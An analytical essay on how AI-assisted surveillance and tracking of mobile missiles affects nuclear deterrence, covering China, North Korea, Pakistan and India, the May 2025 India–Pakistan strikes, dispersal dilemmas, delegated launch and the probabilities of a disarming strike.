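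The threat from accurate conventional weapons is harder to separate from the threat from surveillance. These weapons endanger China's silos even without better tracking, which gives China a reason to build more silos and to launch on warning. But a conventional attack on China's mobile missiles would need sensors to guide it, so if China's planners fear such an attack, they must also fear the sensors.

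Official language offers some evidence that China is building up its nuclear forces for status. In 2012 Xi described China's missile force as a strategic support for the country's position as a major power, and in 2015 he made it a full service, the Rocket Force. Silo fields and parades also display a country's strength more clearly than missiles hidden on trucks. But status doesn't explain why China also built early-warning satellites, which few people see. Domestic politics may matter too, since a more powerful Rocket Force can press for a larger budget, but there is little evidence of such bargaining because China's political system is closed.

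The timing only partly supports surveillance as the cause. Commercial satellite photographs revealed the three silo fields in 2021, so China had planned them before the NRO launched its new constellation, and years before any dedicated American ground-tracking satellite. China may have acted on a forecast of better surveillance, as the Soviet planners did. Missile defence fits the dates better, because the United States began deploying interceptors against long-range missiles in 2004, although it said they were meant for North Korea.

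China's warhead production also slowed while the United States was adding hundreds of satellites. The Pentagon's figures imply an increase of about 100 warheads a year between 2020 and 2024, but SIPRI estimates only about 20 in 2025. To go from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year. The slowdown might reflect a shortage of plutonium or enriched uranium rather than less concern about American tracking. Zee News, citing a Telegraph investigation of satellite images, reports construction at seven Chinese sites connected with nuclear research, production and testing. This suggests China is preparing for further growth.

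China's continued investment in mobile missiles is evidence that surveillance alone does not explain its use of silos and launch on warning. A government that expected to lose the ability to hide its mobile launchers would have little reason to keep adding missiles for them. China may be guarding against several threats at once, with mobile launchers in case they can still be hidden and silos with launch on warning in case they cannot.

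## What smaller nuclear powers do when they can be tracked

China is rich enough to build silos and mobile launchers at the same time. North Korea, with about 60 warheads, and Pakistan, with about 170, are less able to do both. In 2020 Bracken judged that both countries had been slow to appreciate what better tracking could do to a small force. Since then North Korea has tested several new ways of launching missiles, and Pakistan has fought a four-day conflict in which India struck its air bases.

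### Why small arsenals feel the pressure first

An attacker usually has less road to search in a small country. North Korea has about 26,000 kilometres of road, according to American government estimates, and little of it is paved. That is about 130 kilometres for each of its 200 launchers. Pakistan has about ten times as much road and 126 launchers, or roughly 2,100 kilometres per launcher. Heavy launchers can't use every road or bridge, so an attacker has less road to search than these totals.

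Short distances also help the attacker. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 300 kilometres in about six minutes. A launcher driving at 50 km/h travels only five kilometres in that time. But with a conventional warhead, India would still have to track the launcher for those six minutes or strike while it was parked.

The people who run a small missile force may be easier to follow than its trucks. Bracken guesses that about 20,000 people work in a programme like North Korea's or Pakistan's, including crews, guards and technicians. That is a small number for modern databases. In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he suggests that an attacker could locate them with the fake phone towers that police use to find suspects. This works only if crews carry phones, which their commanders can forbid.

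A small nuclear power also has to fear conventional attack, because its launchers are soft targets that cluster bombs can destroy. Bracken argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* that conventional strikes might look safer than nuclear ones because they would kill far fewer civilians, which could tempt a government to strike first. An attacker could also use conventional weapons first, then nuclear ones on whatever survived, or threaten to do so unless the other side surrendered.

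North Korea's air defences are another weakness, because much of the equipment is of old Soviet design. A country's size matters less if its enemies lack good sensors. Israel is about a fifth the size of North Korea, but none of its regional enemies has enough satellites and aircraft to track its launchers.

### Borrowed and commercial sensors

South Korea had no military spy satellites of its own until December 2023. By late 2025 it had launched five, one with cameras and four with imaging radar. The South Korean military expects them to image a given place about every two hours. That is not often enough to track a launcher, but South Korea also flies American-made Global Hawk drones and receives American intelligence, which help fill the gaps in coverage.

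India and Pakistan have partners too. A 2020 agreement gives India access to American maps and satellite data, which can help it aim missiles. In July 2025 a senior Indian general said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian forces during that year's conflict. Pakistan's army chief denied receiving outside support.

A state that depends on an ally's sensors may lose access to them when it needs them most. The United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, during its war with Russia. An ally that feared a nuclear crisis could likewise cut off South Korea or Pakistan, so both have a reason to buy their own satellites.

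Commercial imagery is available to nearly anyone, but it is more useful for studying bases than for tracking launchers, which may move before the next satellite passes. After the 2025 conflict, newspapers used it to check which Pakistani airfields India had damaged. Even a poor country can use years of such images to list places to watch.

### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but since the early 2010s it has had a plan, called Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean missiles on the ground if an attack appears imminent. It also has missile defences and a plan for massive conventional strikes on North Korea's leaders. The United States would contribute sensors and weapons, and the two allies have a joint plan for finding and destroying North Korean missiles.

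South Korean officials have described Kill Chain as a 30-minute sequence, with one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to hit it. Many of North Korea's older missiles burn liquid fuel, which crews may have to load shortly before launch. If fueling kept a missile in the open for, say, 45 minutes, South Korea would have 15 minutes to spare.

A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory with its fuel inside. If its crew needed only ten minutes in the open, it would be gone 20 minutes before the South Korean weapon arrived. South Korea could cut the last step to about five minutes by using a ballistic missile based nearby. The whole sequence would then take ten minutes, which leaves no time to check the target again.

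Solid fuel therefore gives a South Korean president a reason to attack earlier, while the launchers are still in their shelters. The evidence would be weaker then, perhaps only unusual radio traffic or trucks gathering at a base. North Korea might produce the same signs by preparing for an exercise, or by dispersing its launchers because it feared a South Korean attack.

### North Korea's answers

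North Korea has made its launches harder to predict. In September 2021 it fired short-range missiles from a railway wagon. A year later it fired one from beneath a reservoir, and in March 2023 it appeared to fire another from a silo. It first tested a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. In August 2024 it displayed what it said were 250 new launchers for short-range missiles.

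A searcher who has learned to recognise launch trucks must now also watch trains, lakes and possible silos. A silo or a lake doesn't move, so an attacker who finds it can keep it on a target list. A railway wagon can be hidden in a tunnel or among freight traffic, but it can't leave the track. Because each method has a different weakness, an attack that exploited one weakness might leave the missiles based in other ways intact.

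North Korea also benefits from having more launchers than warheads. Suppose 60 of its 200 launchers each carried a nuclear warhead and the attacker couldn't tell which. If the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of the launchers, 20 would survive, and the chance that none of them was nuclear would be less than one in a thousand. If it destroyed 98 per cent, four would survive, and that chance would be about 24 per cent. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every launcher, even though 140 of them carried no nuclear warhead.

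In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that keeps sole authority over its nuclear weapons with Kim Jong Un but requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law also permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders, even a conventional one, is imminent.

The law is a direct answer to South Korea's threat against the North Korean leadership. If North Korean officers followed it, killing Kim would no longer prevent nuclear retaliation. The law does not specify who would give the order after his death or how they would confirm an attack. South Korea can't safely assume that North Korea's threat to retaliate is a bluff, but there is no public evidence that a working automatic system exists.

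South Korea has since added to the threat. In October 2024 it set up a strategic command to control its most powerful conventional weapons and publicly displayed the Hyunmoo-5, a bunker-destroying missile with a warhead of about eight tons. Kim has more reason to let others fire nuclear weapons without him as South Korea gets better at reaching his bunkers.

North Korea's programme is only partly a response to tracking. Kristensen and Korda describe its new medium-range missiles as highly manoeuvrable and designed to evade missile defences. It is also developing larger intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-19 and Hwasong-20, that might carry several warheads each. Multiple warheads would help against American interceptors but make each launcher a more valuable target. The new launch methods and the 2022 law are much better evidence that North Korea fears its missiles will be attacked on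 the ground.

### India and Pakistan

India is watching Pakistan's launchers while trying to hide its own from China. In 2024 it approved a plan for 52 new surveillance satellites. If all of them flew in low orbit and each could observe a given part of Pakistan twice a day, evenly spaced passes would be about 14 minutes apart. A launcher could drive 12 kilometres between passes. The gaps will be longer in cloudy weather because some of the satellites will carry cameras, which can't see through cloud as radar can. India lost a new radar satellite in a failed launch in May 2025. Pakistan has far fewer satellites and depends heavily on Chinese technology.

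India has made some of its missiles quicker to use by sealing them in canisters. A canister protects the missile and also serves as its launch tube, so the crew has less to assemble in the open. Kristensen and Korda think canisters and submarine patrols may mean that India is starting to keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime. They estimate that India has put a small number of warheads aboard one submarine that patrols occasionally. National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) gives the number as 12.

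If India kept its warheads mounted on its missiles, it would not need a visible convoy to bring the two together in a crisis. But it would lose the safety of storing them apart, and Pakistan would get less warning that India was preparing its weapons.

In September 2025 India test-fired its Agni-Prime missile from a railway launcher. The Indian rail network is nearly 70,000 kilometres long and full of ordinary trains, which makes a missile train harder to identify. An enemy can still map every line in advance and cut the track near a known depot. India's submarines avoid that problem only if they can leave port unseen and patrol quietly.

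Pakistan developed its short-range weapons in response to a different threat, India's planning for rapid, limited attacks across the border. The Nasr, a truck-mounted missile first tested in 2011, has a range of about 60 to 70 kilometres. It is meant to threaten Indian troops with a small nuclear weapon before they can get far into Pakistan.

To reach those troops, the Nasr has to be close to the front, where it is most exposed to Indian drones and artillery. Commanders might have to move it there early in a war and decide quickly whether to use it. Pakistani officials say control over its use would remain centralised. But that would make the radio link from headquarters to the launchers a valuable target, and Pakistan would have more reason to delegate authority if it expected to lose the link.

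Pakistan could hide some weapons from India on submarines, but Kristensen and Korda consider its sea-based force still in development and testing. Its submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, has a stated range of 450 kilometres, too short to reach Delhi from the sea. Pakistan is also developing the Ababeel, a land-based missile designed to carry several warheads, but more than six years passed between its successful tests. Carrying several warheads would help against Indian missile defences but do little to hide the launcher.

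### What India struck in May 2025

India attacked Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, cites the conflict as a case in which autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting attacked nuclear-related infrastructure, but he offers no evidence for this. India did hit bases that may have a nuclear role, but whether it hit a warhead store is disputed, and nothing published so far shows that AI selected the targets.

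There is good evidence that India struck the bases. Kristensen and Korda write that India hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India struck at least 11 sites on the night of 9–10 May, and commercial satellite images confirm attacks on most of the air bases it named. The damage was limited. India cratered runways at Sargodha, but images from 11 May showed repairs, and there was no clear evidence that it had hit any aircraft in the damaged hangars.

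One of the targets, the Nur Khan air base, shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. The division's offices are more than a kilometre away. The attack showed that India could hit the compound, but it was not necessarily aimed at nuclear command. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistani officials feared their command system would be next.

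The dispute about a warhead store concerns the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, where many analysts think Pakistan has underground nuclear facilities. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti said on 12 May, "we have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there", according to The War Zone's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict*. Later that month, the Stimson Center paper called the evidence for a strike minimal. The rumour had spread through false reports of radiation leaks and through videos of doubtful origin, at least one from another conflict.

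In July, Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) reported that the satellite-image analyst Damien Symon thought India might have hit the hills as a warning. The Free Press Journal's *Satellite Images Indicate Possible Indian Missile Strike On Pakistan’s Kirana Hills* reports that he based his claim on a Google Earth image from June that he thought showed the point of impact. This evidence makes a strike somewhere in the hills more plausible than it was in May. But an impact mark does not show what India was aiming at, and a weapon that missed another target could have made it.

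India used Harpy and Harop drones, which home in on radar emissions and so may count as autonomous. But India aimed them at air-defence radars, and homing in on a radio signal does not require machine learning. Drone attacks on 8 and 9 May may have weakened the defences before the larger strikes on the air bases. No crewed aircraft is known to have crossed the border, so India never had the control of the air that helped the attackers find launchers in Iran.

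All the confirmed targets were fixed sites, so the conflict is little evidence of India's ability to track launchers. It is better evidence of how a conventional war can threaten a nuclear force even if the attacker can't track its launchers. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* quotes SIPRI's warning that such strikes, together with disinformation, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". The headline's claim that a crisis nearly happened is stronger than SIPRI's warning that there was a risk of one.

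### Bracken's argument about dispersal

Once a crisis begins, a small nuclear power has to decide whether to send its launchers out of their bases. Bracken argues that dispersal protects the launchers and signals resolve, but may also provoke the attack the government fears.

| Decision | If no attack follows | If an attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers stay in their bases | Ordinary peacetime conditions continue | The enemy may destroy most of the force |
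| Launchers disperse | Tension and the risk of accidents rise | More launchers survive, but dispersal may have caused the attack |

Suppose an attack would destroy 95 per cent of the launchers in their bases and 60 per cent after dispersal. Dispersal reduces the expected loss only if it raises the chance of attack by less than about 58 per cent (0.95 ÷ 0.6 = 1.58). If the chance is 5 per cent with the launchers in their bases, it must stay below about 8 per cent after they disperse.

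If better tracking lets the enemy destroy 85 per cent of the dispersed launchers, dispersal reduces the expected loss only when it raises the chance of attack by less than about 12 per cent. Tracking therefore makes dispersal less useful without making it less alarming to the enemy. A government might still disperse its launchers because it cares more about keeping a few weapons than about the expected loss.

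Bracken thinks a smaller state might move its launchers mainly to frighten a rival or bring a major power into the crisis, and he compares this with the American bomber alerts of the Cold War. Such a signal works only if the other side notices it. In 1962 the United States did not know where many Soviet missiles were, so it could notice an alert without being able to attack everything involved. With better sensors, a rival that sees the launchers move could also use those observations to target them.

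A dispersal also has several stages that an enemy could misread. Bracken believes many newer nuclear states keep missiles and warheads a fixed distance apart in the field, perhaps half a kilometre to five kilometres. Crews then bring them together and fit the warhead while the missile lies flat. A government might send out a few unarmed missiles as a warning, but an enemy who saw the trucks could mistake them for the start of a full dispersal.

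With no full dispersal to study, Bracken relies mostly on Cold War comparisons. South Asian crises offer some evidence that smaller moves attract outside attention. Bruce Riedel, an American official who attended the talks that ended the 1999 Kargil conflict, later wrote that the United States had detected Pakistani nuclear preparations. President Clinton confronted Pakistan's prime minister about them, and he seemed surprised. Pakistani officials denied the preparations. If Riedel was right, Washington may have received a signal that the prime minister did not mean to send.

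The May 2025 conflict may be a second example. On 9 May new intelligence alarmed American officials, and Vice President Vance called India's prime minister before that night's heavy strikes. The Americans may have seen preparations to fire conventional missiles, but according to the Stimson Center paper, these alone probably would not have caused such concern. The paper suggests that they may have seen a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. It says such changes had drawn the United States into earlier crises, and that Pakistan sometimes seems to have intended this.

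Both examples support Bracken's claim about signalling better than his claim about provocation. India struck Pakistani bases hours after Vance's call, but it said it was responding to drone attacks, and there is no evidence that it knew of any change in nuclear readiness. A case from October 1969 also counts against the provocation claim. China feared a Soviet attack and put its few nuclear missiles on alert, but the Soviet Union did not strike. Soviet sensors at the time could not follow launchers closely, so the case is only a partial guide to a crisis today.

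### Delegated and automatic launch

If an enemy can find the leaders or cut their communications, surviving launchers may never receive an order. A country can guard against this by giving officers advance permission to fire under certain conditions, which Bracken calls pre-delegation. Similarly, each British prime minister writes sealed instructions that the commanders of the country's missile submarines are to open only if an attack has destroyed the government.

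Pre-delegation costs little and makes an attack on the leadership less attractive. A British submarine commander can wait at sea and check whether the government still exists, but a launcher crew under attack may have only minutes, with drones overhead and no working radio. The crew might also mistake jamming for the loss of its government.

Bracken describes a riskier arrangement called negative control, under which a unit fires unless it regularly receives a coded signal not to. If 50 launchers each need a signal every two hours, headquarters has to deliver 600 signals a day. If each signal has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, and one missed signal triggers a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 45 per cent a day. Crews could reduce this risk by waiting for several missed signals in a row, but an enemy's jamming could block them all.

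The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, officers in a bunker could launch command rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. Leaving the launch to officers reduced the risk of a mistake. A smaller state may have too few sensors to tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one, and North Korea's law permits a nuclear response to either.

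### Cost and danger compared

Smaller powers can combine these measures with more weapons, deception, foreign equipment or a stronger ally's protection. The table compares them.

| Option | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| More weapons | Bomb material, launchers and crews | Rivals build more weapons or sensors |
| Delegated launch | Little money, but less political control | Mistaken or unauthorised use |
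| Deception | Usually cheap, but crews need practice | It may fail without the owner knowing |
| Outside help | Political concessions and dependence | The supplier may withdraw or learn secrets |
| A protector | Less freedom to act alone | The protector may stay out of the war |

Deception is often more effective than building more weapons. North Korea has enough bomb material for at least 90 warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda. If an attacker could destroy 90 per cent of its warheads, expanding the arsenal from 60 to 90 would raise the average number of survivors from six to nine. Keeping 60 but hiding them well enough to cut the losses to 80 per cent would leave an average of 12.

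Armed forces may still choose more weapons over deception, since they can count new launchers but can't tell how many enemy analysts a decoy has fooled. In the essay for The Strategy Bridge, Bracken points out that it is hard to prove deception will work, because a spy may already have revealed the plan. He therefore doubts that international agreements could hold smaller powers to minimal arsenals once they believe their weapons are vulnerable.

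Outside help can improve a defence quickly. In November 2024 a senior South Korean official said that Russia had given North Korea air-defence missiles. Pakistan had modern Chinese air defences when it fought India in 2025. They may have helped to shoot down Indian aircraft on the first day of fighting, but India still hit Pakistani air bases on the last day. A foreign supplier also knows how its equipment works and may decide which secrets to share with others.

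A stronger ally can make up for a country's weak forces if the enemy believes the ally will fight. North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961 and signed another with Russia in 2024. Pakistan has close military ties with China but no comparable public promise of defence. Even Britain depends on the United States for its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda note that the Trump administration's unpredictability has raised doubts about that partnership. Britain's planned purchase of 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft would make it more dependent on Washington. An enemy would also know where the aircraft are based.

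### Whether smaller powers were slow to respond

Bracken's 2020 criticism no longer fits North Korea well, if it ever did. North Korea was already testing solid-fuel mobile missiles in 2019 and has since tried launches from rail, water and apparently silos. Its 2022 law also addresses the loss of its leaders. These are responses to the danger of a first strike, whether or not North Korean planners were thinking specifically about AI and satellites.

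Pakistan's response is harder to judge. It developed the Nasr, Babur-3 and Ababeel missiles before 2020, but mainly in response to Indian troops and missile defences rather than to tracking. Its stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads, and its submarine force is unfinished. After the 2025 conflict it announced a new army rocket force for conventional missiles, which would let it strike back without using nuclear weapons but would not hide its nuclear launchers. It may also have improved its camouflage, radio discipline or decoys in secret, since states that rely on such measures have good reason not to announce them.

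Bracken's second criticism, that these states had not understood how a full dispersal could start a war, has held up better. Neither North Korea nor Pakistan has published an arrangement for telling a rival that a dispersal is defensive. North Korea's law could make the problem worse, because South Korean commanders who saw launchers leaving their bases would have to consider that the launch crews might already have permission to fire.

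## How the race changes the risk of nuclear war

A commander who sees enemy launchers leaving their bases must judge what attacking them would achieve. If a few launchers escaped and fired, the attacker could lose several cities. How much danger better tracking adds therefore depends on how close an attacker could come to destroying every launcher, and on how close each government thinks an attacker could come.

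### The odds of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that the attacker destroys all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, one survives on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is still only 37 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that two or fewer survive |
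|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | more than 99.9% |

The first column covers the whole sequence of detecting, identifying, tracking and hitting a target. To reach 99 per cent overall, the attacker has to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time at each step. The last column matters for a government that would accept losing a city or two. Such a government might find 99 per cent tempting, but one that wanted to lose nothing would not.

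An attacker can improve its odds against silos by firing more warheads at each. Press estimates that two warheads from American Minuteman missiles had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and about a 96 per cent chance in 2023. At 96 per cent per silo, the chance of destroying all of 100 silos is only 1.7 per cent. But Press says greater accuracy now makes it practical to aim three warheads at one silo, because the warheads are less likely to destroy one another. If the warheads miss independently of one another, a third would raise the chance per silo to about 99.2 per cent and the chance of destroying all 100 to about 45 per cent.

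Destroying a mobile launcher takes more warheads than destroying a fixed one. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) used a model from the American research organisation RAND to estimate how many. If the warheads arrive ten minutes after the last update on a launcher's position, covering the area it could have reached takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads, and any launcher whose last reported position was wrong would survive.

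### Errors that affect many launchers at once

The table treats the outcome for each launcher as independent so that we can multiply the chances, but real errors often have a common cause. Software that mistakes one disguised launcher for a freight truck will probably make the same mistake with every launcher that has the same disguise.

Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any launcher its software can recognise. The owner has disguised 20 of its 100 launchers, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the disguise works. The disguise lowers the chance of destroying all 100 only from 37 to 33 per cent, but it raises the chance that five or more survive from 0.3 per cent to more than 10 per cent, because at least 20 launchers survive if it works.

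Better sensors do not solve this problem if the disguise also works against them. An attacker that never missed a launcher it recognised would still have a 10 per cent chance of facing 20 surviving launchers. It could not easily measure that chance beforehand, because a thousand successful trials against undisguised launchers would not test the disguise. Shared errors can also favour the attacker, as in the earlier example of a single radio network that reveals every launcher's position.

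### Striking before the launchers disperse

An attacker that doubts it can track launchers on the road has a reason to strike while they are in their garages. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible kind of attack. Most weapons would be in known places, and missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

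Surveillance of the bases can also put pressure on the attacker to strike quickly. Suppose 100 launchers are in garages and 25 leave each hour, and an attack destroys 98 per cent of those still in garages and 60 per cent of those in the field. If the attacker notices the departures after half an hour and its missiles land half an hour later, about 12 launchers survive. If it waits until all the launchers have left, 40 survive. An attacker whose leaders think war is coming would have to decide within minutes whether to strike.

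If the attacker can destroy 95 per cent of the launchers in the field, about three survive an early attack and five survive a late one, so it gains little by striking early. The temptation to strike early is therefore greatest when a country can watch bases well but track dispersed launchers badly. Current capabilities against Russia and China are closer to this than to either blindness or complete tracking. The other weapons that would survive, especially those on submarines, deter an attacker.

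### Using weapons for fear of losing them

The owner of the launchers may fire first because it expects an attack. Suppose its leaders estimate the damage to their country at 100 if the enemy strikes first and 80 if they strike first, since the enemy would retaliate with its surviving weapons. Striking first reduces the expected damage only if they think the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If better tracking let them destroy more of the enemy's weapons and cut the second figure to 50, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. The enemy's leaders can do the same calculation, and each side's fear of the other raises its estimate of the chance of attack.

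This calculation applies best to two powers that can each destroy many of the other's weapons. A first strike by a small nuclear state would do little to reduce American retaliation, so the state's two figures are almost equal and it gains from striking first only if it is nearly certain of an attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the view that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. This view is most plausible if their leaders already consider an attack inevitable, or hope that using nuclear weapons will stop an invasion.

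Geist and Lohn's model suggests that conventional weapons could destroy mobile launchers if fired from only a few minutes away. The chance would last only minutes, so the attacker would feel pressure to take it. But the attacker would first have to move its forces close to the launchers, which could convince their owner that it had to fire soon or lose them.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before responding to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. But the victim might see the attack as the first stage of a disarming strike. It could reach that conclusion by mistake, because some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

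### Launch on warning and false alarms

A government that expects to lose its launchers can adopt launch on warning, which makes it less dependent on hiding them. In 2018, Geist and Lohn thought Russia was already moving towards this policy. In their account, Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles, but fear of American tracking contributed to its renewed investment in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. An attack would probably destroy the silos, so Russia would have to launch the missiles before the warheads landed. Geist and Lohn inferred this motive, but Russian officials have more often cited American missile defences as the reason for new weapons.

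Launch on warning makes false alarms more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it wrongly set off the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

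Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year and a 0.1 per cent chance of firing each time. The chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is about 3 per cent. With three such countries, it is about 9 per cent. If shorter warning times then raised the chance of firing per alarm to 1 per cent, it would be about 60 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a small change in posture can matter more over decades than the remote possibility of a perfect first strike.

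A state might go further and delegate or automate the decision to launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that governments might do so if they expected artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) to neutralise their arsenals. A weak state might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, because enough explosions could disrupt the world's climate. Missile defences could not stop that. All of these measures raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

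### Trusting the software too much

A small error in a classifier's stated accuracy can cause a large error in the estimated odds that a disarming strike will succeed. If officials tell a president that they can destroy each of 100 launchers with 99 per cent probability, the chance of destroying them all appears to be 37 per cent. If the true figure for each launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.6 per cent, about 60 times lower.

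Leaders may be more sceptical than this danger implies. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubted that he would simply accept it. Even if he did, he might not be confident enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested system.

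People who work with the software every day may trust it more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a common pattern in how people adopt new technology. At first they expect too much of it and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit called automation bias. After it disappoints them, they may distrust it even when it has improved. Ideally their trust would match how well the system works, but armed forces get few chances to check this for systems that detect nuclear attacks.

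Horowitz also gives reasons to think governments will be careful. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. American policy in 2022 required human involvement in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But automation bias affects those humans too. An officer in Petrov's position who had seen a warning program perform well for years might accept its next alarm.

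An attacker can also trust too much in its ability to deceive. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker that thinks it has found a pattern of launches that the enemy's software will classify as harmless. If the attacker is wrong, it will start a nuclear war believing that nobody will retaliate in time.

### More launchers and a harder target

States can also respond to tracking by building more weapons. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them is 37 per cent when there are 100 and less than 2 per cent when there are 400. This helps in a crisis, but it prolongs the arms race if the rival responds with more warheads, sensors or missile defences.

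A larger arsenal also makes any war more destructive and gives more crews a chance to make a mistake. Geist and Lohn add that a technology can start an arms race even if it never works, and give missile defence as a historical example. A state cannot easily wait for proof that the technology works, because new silos, launchers and warheads take years to build.

### When a tracking system only seems to work

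Geist and Lohn's main argument is that a tracking system is destabilising if others believe it works. A government that feared for its launchers might build more, put them on alert or fire early, even if the enemy's software failed to recognise most of them. The enemy could also use that fear to extract concessions without attacking.

A system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works completely. Nobody would start a nuclear war with a system that finds only half the launchers. If a system found every launcher and both sides knew it, the launchers' owner might back down, because it would have nothing left to fight with. Between these extremes, the attacker may be tempted to gamble on an attack, while the owner still has enough weapons to fire first.

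This argument concerns only the risk of war; a perfect tracking system would still be a disaster for the hunted state, since its rival could dictate terms. Any country would also have to build an imperfect system before a perfect one, so each side would still have to get through the dangerous period. Experts at the RAND workshops behind the paper agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

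The workshops took place in May and June 2017 and drew 15 to 19 people each. The participants' views are informed opinion rather than evidence from tests, and they disagreed on the central question of whether AI could enable states to track and target each other's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the forces' owners could prevent this by fooling the software.

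The claim about belief has some historical support, since Soviet planners prepared for stronger silos years before they expected satellites to endanger their mobile missiles. There is no comparable evidence that a nearly effective system is worse, because outsiders have never been able to observe what happens when one country comes close to tracking another's whole dispersed force.

### Is concealment eroding?

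Lieber and Press concluded in 2017 that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. In a 2023 chapter, Press divides experts into optimists and pessimists. Optimists think even a small chance of losing a city or two will deter almost any attacker. Pessimists think deterrence must also work against a desperate or enraged enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation has to be practically certain. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed states have chosen their forces as pessimists would, with China the main exception until recently.

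If better tracking raised an attacker's chance of destroying each of 100 launchers from 90 to 95 per cent, the expected number of survivors would fall from ten to five. Optimists would say that five nuclear explosions deter as well as ten, but pessimists would point out that missile defences might stop five. Lieber and Press can therefore be right that survivability is falling even if nobody can carry out a disarming strike.

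The case for a new era of counterforce is weakest at sea. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) objected that its proponents had given no technically valid basis for a threat to American missile submarines, which casts doubt on such an era for the United States. The objection carries less weight for a country whose deterrent depends on truck-mounted missiles. Even on land, though, the attackers in Iran in 2026 struggled to find the launchers that survived the first days.

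In reply to those who expect the software to be easy to fool, Press argues that machine learning is designed to find subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more data. He adds that even sceptics admit that countries with nuclear forces will feel less confident in those forces. This second point fits Geist and Lohn's argument and does not depend on the software working.

### A large lead in AI

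Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that a disarming strike is not feasible today. He argues that the main obstacle is cost, and that a country with a large lead in AI could remove it by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, defending would cost less. The same reversal could apply to satellites and underwater drones.

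He estimates the savings from the share of aerospace industry spending that goes on office work. At two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers production and launch, including labour and purchased parts.

Given these shares, if AI made all research and administration free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level, not a tenth. A $10 million interceptor would still cost more than $3 million, three times as much as the missile it had to stop. To make it as cheap as the missile, the company would also have to cut production and launch costs by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor would require a cut of about 97 per cent or more.

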